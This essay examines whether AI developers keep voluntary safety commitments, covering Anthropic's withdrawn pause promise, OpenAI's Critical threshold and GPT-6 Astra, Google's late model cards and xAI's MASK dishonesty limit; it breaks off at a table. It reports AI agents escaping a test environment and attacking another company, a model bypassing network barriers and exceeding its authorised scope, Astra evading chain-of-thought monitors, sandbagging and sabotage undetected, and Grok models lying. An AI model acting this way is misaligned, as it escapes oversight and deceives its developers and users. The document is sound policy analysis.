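But Anthropic had also named a specific case in which it might relax its requirements, and the conditions for doing so. Most people would infer that it wouldn't relax them otherwise. Version 3.0 went well beyond that exception. Together with the phrase "public commitment", this gives critics good grounds for calling the change a broken promise, even though Anthropic had kept a general right to amend the policy. The change was also less clearly "in advance", because two weeks earlier Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that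 its models had crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds.

The label matters to anyone trying to enforce the policy, but much less to someone who has already acted on the promise. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause would still have lost the extra pay, even though the policy allowed amendments.

The general claim that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause doesn't establish whether many actually did. Anthropic's own recruits are the most plausible group. Amodei says that many candidates joined because of some responsible practice, but he doesn't say whether the promise to pause was one of those practices. Showing that outside evaluators relied on the promise would require finding a test or a team that somebody funded because they expected Anthropic to stop at a threshold. The laboratory trial on biology is not a clear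 example because Anthropic supported it.

### What the withdrawal cost

The most visible harm to Anthropic was bad press. Mowshowitz writes that almost all mainstream coverage described the company as walking back its core safety promises, citing a *Wall Street Journal* headline as an example. He also reports that some close observers now regard safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. In a second post on the details of version 3.0, he concludes that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left on releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one.

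Some of the ill feeling may have lasted. In late November, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, described mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. By then those critics had other complaints as well, so the February revision can account for only part of the criticism.

No effect of the withdrawal on Anthropic's staff, customers or revenue can be shown. Measuring one would require knowing how many candidates turned Anthropic down over the withdrawal, how many employees left because of it, and whether any customer moved its business or asked for new contract terms. A company has little reason to publish such figures. The withdrawal may still have harmed Anthropic, and the harm could be largest among a few senior researchers, where outsiders see least.

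After withdrawing the commitment, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and it sold shares to the public in November. Those sums mostly reflect what investors expect the company to earn, so even a reputational loss of several billion dollars would be hard to detect in them. Some investors may also have welcomed a policy that made an unplanned halt less likely.

On November 30, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). This pause was narrower than the old promise, which had also covered training. The July policy left such a pause to the company's judgment unless one of the two situations involving competitors applied.

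*Fortune* reported that the shares jumped on the news. A single share-price movement is weak evidence, since investors may have taken the pause as a sign that the unreleased model was very powerful, or reacted to something else. But it counts against the idea that investors always punish a developer for holding back. Anthropic evidently didn't need its old promise in order to pause, but outsiders needed it to know beforehand when the company would pause and to prepare for that.

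### Whether public goals bind

Karnofsky's preferred alternative, ambitious goals without a hard commitment, now has a short record. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the outcomes of the goals that the company has finished, changed or dropped since February:

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29; no follow-up goal |
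| Start one to three experimental security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Complete the first phase of a project on extreme security, including isolated networks | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Counted as complete on July 8 |
| Check that training follows Claude's constitution, the document on how its models should behave | October 1, 2026 | Reworded in July; retired in October |
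| Match outside hackers at finding ways round its safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6, 2026 |

The last and most impressive goal was to develop an internal method for finding prompts that defeat Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to do this combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the outside programme against three generations of classifiers, 24 contests in all. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the outside programme had taken weeks or months.

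Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, and it has yet to publish the full account it plans. The company also had a commercial reason to pursue the goal, since a faster way to find holes in its safeguards is useful with or without a Roadmap. The deadline may still have helped to give the project higher priority, which is how Anthropic says the goals are meant to work.

The goal about Claude's constitution went less well. Anthropic had planned to check regularly whether a sample of its training data fitted the document. It ran the check, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. That is a reasonable ground for dropping the check, but Anthropic also admits that it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended, and it doesn't explain why. The same goal had included an alignment audit before the public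 release of any significantly more capable model. Anthropic still does these audits and lists them among its plans in the main policy, but the Roadmap no longer has a dated goal for them.

The goals therefore constrain Anthropic a little. It met several on time or nearly so, and it publicly recorded the delays. When it moved the date for the security project, it explained that it had shifted people to more urgent security work, which was probably the right decision and would have been difficult under a rigid rule. But a company that can always retire a goal may keep only the ones that fit its business. Meeting most of the archived goals in full would have taken some staff time, whereas a pause could require Anthropic to give up a product launch. There is no evidence in this record of whether Anthropic would keep a goal it could retire if keeping it meant losing a launch.

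### Whether rivals copy good practice

In November 2026 Amodei set out a broader answer to the charge that voluntary promises achieve little. He calls it the "Race to the Top", in which a careful company leads its competitors to improve. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Recruits and customers also press competitors to improve. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions.

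His evidence is his own experience with job candidates who told rival companies why they had turned them down. He names no company, practice or date and gives no figures. He is well placed to notice such a pattern, but he has an obvious interest in believing it. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which would be better evidence of a costly commitment if he had said how much.

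He acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in front, but that staying in front speeds up the whole field. A critic could add that any developer can use this argument to justify going faster.

The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy partly supports him. Other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and at least one has deployed the same kind of classifier. Those practices require fairly little sacrifice from a developer. But Anthropic based its case for version 3.0 on the expectation that other developers would continue if it paused. Both claims can be true if rivals copy only the measures that require little sacrifice, but then the race to the top would not lead them to pause, which is the measure that would matter most in an emergency.

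Other companies can also copy Anthropic's withdrawal. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic says it cannot keep. If rivals wrote their frameworks partly because job candidates kept mentioning Anthropic's, their recruiters can now easily answer a candidate who asks about pausing by saying that Anthropic withdrew its own commitment.

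## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, less than six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI was developing a model that might have crossed the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI had to stop developing such a model until it had specified the safeguards the model would need. The company paused some of the work, continued the rest under tighter security, and began releasing the model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Other OpenAI models had broken into an outside company's systems in July, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the framework.

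### The rules for High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on April 15, 2025, covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model counts as High if it makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, and as Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

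In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful software flaws and ways to exploit them. OpenAI must keep such a model secure during development and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If the company uses the model on a large scale internally, it also needs safeguards against the model causing harm of its own accord.

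A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- With suitable tools but no human help, it finds zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and builds working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it devises new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carries them out from start to finish.

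OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the test results along with any other evidence and makes a "holistic judgment".

At Critical, the main instruction is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text doesn't include that standard, and its detailed security requirements and examples of safeguards are all for High models. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It therefore postponed defining the Critical standard, the most important part of the framework, as Anthropic did with ASL-4.

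The halt clause is also looser than it appears. It requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards, but not necessarily to publish them. It is unclear whether "further development" covers all work on the model or only training that would make it more capable. The clause appears in a column of "guidelines", though the main text separately requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a Critical model during development.

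A competitor clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are. The clause is stricter than the exception in Anthropic's old policy, which could apply when a rival was only about to reach a threshold.

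Critics still disliked it. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Critics may have overlooked an easier way for competition to affect OpenAI's decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and none of the three conditions applies to that judgment.

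The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### From the July incident to the September release

OpenAI had some warning that its models were improving quickly at hacking. On capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into practice systems, scores rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for another OpenAI model that November. OpenAI said in a December 2025 post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. In May it published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but said the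 Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI acknowledged a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, before the incident, it had not monitored every training run and test in which its models used tools. It had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually restored the work. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, citing the July incident as one of 80, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

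On the night of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

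On August 18, OpenAI disclosed two larger interruptions. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well and often lets it use tools. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security requirements, but a significant amount of other work was still on hold.

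OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 1, designated Astra as Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 recent ones from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary account full control of a well-protected operating system.

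OpenAI applied the stricter label to a model it was about to sell, though it could have used its own definition to avoid doing so. The expert tests it described involved one browser and one operating system, and it might have argued that these two were not "many" critical systems.

The release began on September 3. OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from ordinary users and gave them to a small group of testers, with a wider restricted-access programme to follow. It also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

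### The threshold, the incident or both

OpenAI gave reasons for most of these measures, but it did not always keep the two apart:

| Measure | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Stopping frontier models in research clusters if they could run code or reach the internet | Incident |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | Threshold |
| Monitoring all Astra use with tools | Threshold |
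| Monitoring reinforcement learning and tests with tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor | Both |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | Both in August; mainly the incident in September |
| Holding back the largest run until August 28 | Both |
| Stronger refusals and restricted access for cyber work | Threshold |
| Monitoring Astra for unauthorised actions after release | Both |

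Of the steps that OpenAI explained in two ways, the two-week pause was the most costly. In its August post, OpenAI said that the incident and the finding about Astra had together added urgency to its work, and then introduced the pause. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI paused certain training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to secure its systems. The second account is more specific, and it suggests that OpenAI might have paused even if Astra had stayed below Critical.

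The timing also suggests that the threshold was not the only cause. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Security work was already under way when he spoke, and OpenAI announced its finding about Astra later that week. At an August briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of preparing for similar developments elsewhere, and the company said its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

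OpenAI was also under pressure from Washington. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed security incidents of their own, and that some members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A developer under that pressure has good reason to slow down visibly, whether or not it has promised to.

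The measures applied only to Astra are therefore the best evidence that the framework had an effect. Before August 7, OpenAI's new monitoring covered reinforcement learning and tests with tools. Because of its finding about Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of that model with tools. The company also applied its strictest security requirements to Astra, along with other cyber work, because the model might be Critical. Without a threshold, OpenAI might still have treated its best hacking model more carefully, but it would have had no fixed point at which to start.

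### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, though the amount varies a lot from one kind of work to another. That percentage doesn't count the rest of OpenAI's computing.

This cost continues for as long as the monitoring does, which makes it an installment cost in the language of costly signals, whereas the two-week pause ended when OpenAI resumed training. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended the monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools, which it said had a "significant compute cost". OpenAI could save money by cutting back once public attention moved on, so keeping the monitoring for a year would be stronger evidence of commitment than introducing it in August.

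OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't quantify either. It had not announced a release date for Astra before the August finding, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement, and would have spent some of that time on final testing anyway.

OpenAI's annual revenue was running at more than $40 billion, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If Astra raised revenue by 5 percent, an invented figure, a 27-day delay would cost roughly $150 million in sales. That is a serious sum for one safety decision, though small for a company of this size. The loss could be larger if customers switched to a rival in that time, or almost nothing if they bought access a month later.

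### The text beside the conduct

OpenAI followed some parts of the framework closely and left others unresolved:

| What the framework provides | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Announced stricter controls while Critical was still only a possibility | Yes |
| Use extra safeguards while developing a model forecast to reach Critical | Isolated and monitored Astra, and paused work that fell short | Yes, by its own account |
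| Halt development until it has specified Critical-standard safeguards | Paused some work and continued the rest | Disputable |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a rewrite, then designated Astra under the old text | No |
| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release | Hard to check |
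| Lower requirements because of a rival only on three conditions | Announced no such change | Yes, as far as the public can tell |

OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause, although it could have pointed to Anthropic, which had already released a version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June. But Anthropic described that release as deliberately conservative, so OpenAI would have struggled to prove that its rival lacked comparable safeguards.

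OpenAI published several results on whether the safeguards were sufficient. When testers tried to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap from the hardest tasks in the test involved in the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra in none.

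These are large improvements, but they do not show that the remaining risk was acceptable. The model still did not refuse 8.5 percent of requests. OpenAI also screens for misuse with separate systems, so the true failure rate should be lower, but it did not state in advance what rate would be low enough. When it declared its safeguards sufficient on September 1, it was still running a new round of attacks to test them, though it reported completing new automated rounds by the release.

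OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working on a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the system card it published at release, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

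Astra's ability to evade monitoring matters under the framework, which suggests requiring protections that still work against such an ability as one response to a model that can undermine its safeguards. OpenAI answers that the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. In about 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This answer is reasonable if the alignment tests are right. But OpenAI introduced the monitoring partly as a backup in case those tests are wrong, and Astra's ability to evade it makes that backup weaker.

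### Did the framework work?

The argument that the framework bound OpenAI rests on what the company gave up. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing and had strong reason to release its best model quickly. Yet it announced a possible danger within a day of recognising it, without waiting for proof, then delayed parts of the model's development and restricted some of the model's most marketable abilities. It neither redefined Critical nor kept quiet, though many critics of voluntary commitments would have predicted one or the other.

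This argument is convincing for the measures aimed at Astra but much weaker for the training pauses. Even without a framework, OpenAI is unlikely to have carried on as normal after the Hugging Face incident, because a company whose agents have just attacked another firm will tighten its security. The framework therefore doesn't deserve credit for the whole slowdown. It probably directed more of the security effort at Astra and made OpenAI explain publicly why it was doing so.

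The opposing view is that the framework failed in the situation it was written for, because OpenAI used its own judgment about how much to slow down instead of following a clear instruction to stop. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard. It continued some training and testing of Astra throughout August, restarted its largest run, and released the model without publishing that standard in the framework.

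OpenAI could argue that it complied with the framework's wording. The halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and until September 1 OpenAI had found only that Critical was possible. The framework also required OpenAI to specify safeguards, and by August 18 it had described stricter rules for isolating its systems and monitoring its models. Those rules might count as the missing standard, even though they appeared in a blog post.

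But under this defence, the halt clause would almost never apply. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so the model was never officially Critical without also being officially safe enough to release. Any developer that controls the timing of both findings can arrange this, even in good faith, because proving that a model has crossed a threshold takes time. A halt that started when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical would have applied from August 7 and would have been much harder to satisfy.

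OpenAI does not answer this criticism directly in its posts about Astra. It comes closest in its August 18 post, where it argues that recent progress called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, which it promises to revise. That explains why the old text was inadequate, but not why the company had no Critical standard ready when it had known since at least December that its models' hacking ability was rising fast and had treated a model as High since February.

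On the evidence, OpenAI followed the framework's general purpose more closely than its most specific promise. It took extra care with a dangerous model, as it had said it would. But a reader of the halt clause in 2025 who expected all work on a Critical model to stop would have been wrong, and could not have learned this from the text.

The July incident points to a different weakness. OpenAI had rated no model above High at that time, so the halt clause did not apply. For High models, the framework concentrated on security, release and large-scale internal use, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for released products would have prevented the attack. If so, it had suitable safeguards but no rule requiring it to use them during testing.

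### GPT-6.1 Astra and the move to safety cases

OpenAI paused work again after releasing Astra. On September 20, a model in training bypassed the barriers meant to keep it off the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported in November that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This pause was broader than August's, and OpenAI attributed it to an incident rather than to a new threshold.

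Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped plans to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI has since cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for a model that exceeds its instructions. It treats such behaviour as a problem that safeguards must handle once a model is already dangerous for another reason. OpenAI may have used the framework to decide that GPT-6.1 Astra's safeguards were insufficient, but it has not said so.

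*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, describes a different approach. OpenAI argued that it should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety cases, which the aviation and nuclear industries use, are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a particular system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" because it did not think it could yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

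By November, OpenAI was presenting the approach as part of its normal process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI now thinks it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it uses tools to monitor all internal use of them. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

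A safety case can address dangers that a list of thresholds misses, such as a model of ordinary ability that ignores the limits set on it. But it gives outsiders less information beforehand. A threshold identifies a condition that should trigger action, so people can later check whether the developer acted. With a safety case, the developer makes a separate argument for each model, and outsiders may not know what evidence it will accept until it has decided.

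It is also unclear who inside OpenAI is responsible for the judgment. The *Financial Times* reported in August that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW recounted that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders in these areas all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* described a single change of leadership. The newspaper and OpenAI disagree about whether a team still exists, although they describe much of the new arrangement in the same way.

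The change did not violate the framework, which assigns decisions to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership. Moving specialists closer to the engineers could help the specialists act on what they find, but they may find it harder to object if they work in the teams that build the product. The November post adds a small reason for concern because it says OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the framework says the group reviews every deployment covered by the policy. The looser wording may just refer to decisions made earlier in training.

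### Waiting for a new framework

OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite the framework, but there was still no sign of a replacement in November. The newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page on November 10 covered a system for stopping AI workloads, a new cyber model and violence prevention. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI could have published a new version elsewhere or later in the month. OpenAI released the cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers on November 5 with a Critical rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had therefore released a second Critical model without a public Critical standard.

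In 2025 Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their models approached them. OpenAI has announced changes in the opposite direction, with more monitoring and stricter requirements before training, but its new text could still make a halt less likely by replacing the clause with a case-by-case review.

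On November 30, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed rules for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would agree on a series of capability limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. The first limit would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor its models, an ability that had weakened with Astra. OpenAI argued that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that common rules would let companies be careful without falling behind.

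OpenAI's proposal would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculated them with internal code. The proposal also does not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

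OpenAI said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This makes its existing competitor clause difficult to use honestly, because the company must rigorously confirm what a rival has done before lowering its own safeguards. Outside testers can build a test for the hacking abilities that OpenAI calls Critical, because that definition is public, but they cannot build one for whether a model's safeguards meet OpenAI's Critical standard until the company publishes it.

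## Google's late safety report and xAI's numerical threshold

OpenAI dealt with Astra while Congress and the press were watching it closely. Most safety promises get far less attention when it is time to keep them. In 2025, Google released a model about three weeks before the safety report that should have accompanied it, and xAI released a coding model that failed a numerical test xAI had published six days earlier. Outsiders could check both promises using public documents, and neither promise had become urgent because of an accident.

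### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google first promised to publish safety results when it and six other companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. It agreed to report the safety evaluations it had run on each significant new model it released to the public, along with the model's limitations and effects on society. The commitments set no deadline for these reports. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google also promised to be open about how it applied its framework.

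On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "experimental". Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. Google did not publish a system card, which it calls a "model card", at the time. In early April the company told the technology site TechCrunch that it had held the card back because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model became generally available.

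The model card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release and two months before general availability. It was short, gave little detail on tests for dangerous capabilities and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, so readers couldn't tell how close the model had come to any of Google's thresholds. Google published more information later that spring.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Among other things, they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google told *Time* magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks.

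Google's better defence is that it had never promised a date. This makes a charge of lateness hard to prove, and Google could deny the breach without changing anything. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because the White House text covered public releases and millions of people could use this model. If the label exempted a model, a developer could delay its report for as long as it kept the label. The visible consequences were some critical coverage and a letter that arrived four months after the model card.

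Google's reporting has since improved. It published a separate report on its framework evaluations for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. A new dispute followed in February 2026. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

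The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start, and that the public spent that week using a frontier model while Google cited its predecessor's evaluation.

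The inference is plausible but unproven. Part of the score increase could come from extra reasoning time, since the comparison is between a slow mode and an ordinary one. The rule that Gallagher quotes also requires Google to evaluate the model, and Google claims to have done so. The real complaint is that nobody outside Google could check this, which was also a problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### xAI's rule on lying

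xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was later than Google with its reports but more exact in its promises. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework and planned an updated version within three months. It took six. In July the company released Grok 4, then its most capable model, with no system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. The card and the finished framework are both dated August 20, more than a month after that report.

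xAI's finished framework included a numerical threshold, which is rare. Its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model states what it believes when pressed to lie. xAI included the threshold because it thinks a tendency to deceive could make people more likely to lose control of an AI system.

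The test has to separate lying from being wrong, and it does this in three steps, which xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) sets out. The tester first puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. In an invented example, the model might be writing for a company that wants to deny a data breach described in its own files. The tester then asks about the same fact in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model believes. Finally, the tester compares the answers. The dishonesty rate is

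P(lie) = questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it ÷ all questions

The honesty score is 1 − P(lie). A model does not count as lying if it dodges the question or gives different answers each time someone asks neutrally, so a model that is often evasive can still score high.

A limit of one lie in two is lax, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls it "comically bad". When its author reposted the essay a week later, he added that xAI had not replied. He also objected, more fundamentally, that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model could tell the truth about a data breach and still sabotage its developer's safety research, or lie freely in role-play without being dangerous. On this view, the rule was easy to check but would have done very little to protect people even if xAI had always followed it.

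### A coding model over the limit

xAI published the card for Grok Code Fast 1, a fast model for programming, on August 26. The model lied on 71.9 percent of the questions, far above a limit that was less than a week old.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) accepts that the rate exceeds Grok 4's and suggests that the model's safety training may be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer anything that is not clearly a request for prohibited help. xAI concluded that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was meant for coding and the company did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It rated the overall risk as low, partly because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in biology, chemistry and hacking.

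The card never mentions the limit, so it doesn't claim that the rule did not cover coding models, although people often summarise it that way. xAI gave reasons for not worrying about the number without acknowledging that anything depended on it.

The rule applies to "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding, so its wording gives xAI little support. xAI also notes in the card that people can use Grok Code Fast 1 for general chat, and that it ran the MASK test for this reason. An exception for coding would also fit poorly with the rule's purpose because, as Gallagher argues, the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that runs code and takes actions than with one that only talks.

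The best argument for xAI rests on a passage at the end of its framework that the company did not use. In it, xAI allows that the benefits of deploying a particular "type of release" may outweigh the risks that one benchmark shows. A coding model could be such a type, but xAI's example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that goes only to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers. Grok Code Fast 1 went to ordinary users through partner companies. And if the passage covers any product that xAI judges worth releasing, the limit does not restrict what xAI can release.

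This was a departure from the rule. xAI could have avoided this departure by limiting the rule to general-purpose models in the framework it published six days earlier, when it very probably already had a good idea of how the coding model behaved.

### Scores close to the limit

The coding argument did not apply to the next release, Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model that came out in September and could answer with or without a reasoning step. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without. Customers could use both modes, and the one without reasoning was over the limit.

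xAI had also tried a cheap remedy. Adding a few sentences to the model's standing instructions, telling it to answer truthfully and not to mislead the user, cut the rates to 21 and 54 percent. xAI reports that the instructions it actually deployed did not include any explicit warning against deception, and recommends that developers who need a truthful model add their own. (Elsewhere in the same card the company writes that it did put this remedy in place.) The August framework had listed such an instruction among xAI's existing safeguards. The company would still have needed something more to bring the faster mode under 50 percent, but it left out a step that cost almost nothing and would have brought it close.

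Grok 4.1 followed in November. Its Thinking version, which reasons before it answers, scored 49 percent. xAI's card labels this a dishonesty rate, though Gallagher calls it an honesty rate. If the model had been honest only 49 percent of the time, it would have lied on 51 percent of the questions and failed xAI's threshold. xAI reports that training the model to be honest reduced its lying, but the rate was still higher than Grok 4's, as The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* pointed out.

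| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
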